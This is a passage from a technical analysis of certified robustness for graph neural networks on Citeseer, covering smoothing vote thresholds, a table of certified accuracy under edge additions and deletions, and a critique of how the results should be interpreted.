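The vote share that a certificate requires follows from the two sampling probabilities. A variant contains a given absent edge with probability 0.01. If the attacker adds that edge to the graph, it survives in a variant with probability 0.4. Variants without the edge therefore make up 99% of the total before the attack and 60% after it. Suppose a share $p$ of the variants voted for topic 1, with $p$ at most 99%. In the worst case, all these votes came from variants without the edge, and topic 1 keeps a share of

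$$p\cdot\frac{0.60}{0.99}.$$

This exceeds one half if $p$ is above 82.5%. By the same reasoning, the threshold is about 99.0% of the votes for three added edges and about 95.9% for five deleted edges. These thresholds are approximate because the real calculation also allows for sampling error.

The table shows Citeseer results in percent. Every column of figures after the first gives the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

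| Smoothed network | Correct by majority vote | 1 edge added | 3 edges added | 5 edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 38.3 | 15.6 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN trained against LR-BCD | 35.3 | 26.8 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Ordinary GPRGNN | 56.2 | 50.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median GDC | 63.5 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD | 72.3 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

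For about 69% of nodes, then, the smoothed GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD predicts the correct class, and adding up to three edges anywhere in the graph cannot change that prediction. The guarantee applies to each node separately and only to the voting ensemble. It does not cover the roughly 91 changes the attacker could make at ε = 25%.

These figures make it hard to attribute all of GPRGNN's robustness to hidden gradients. They do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, though, because the adversarially trained networks were also trained on pseudo-labels, and the certificate results include no network with self-training alone. Gosch and colleagues also average certified accuracy over all nodes. If those include nodes from the training graph, memorized pseudo-labels would raise the average.

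The random variants strongly favor networks that make little use of the edges. On average, a variant of Citeseer gives each paper about 21 random neighbors and keeps only about 1.4 of its real ones. A classifier that reads only a paper's words would make the same prediction in every variant, so it would be certified against any number of edge changes.

The GPRGNN trained with local budgets was 72.3% accurate on these nearly random graphs and 73.7% accurate on the clean test graph. The two figures may cover different sets of papers, but their closeness suggests that this network needed Citeseer's real citations for very few of its correct predictions.
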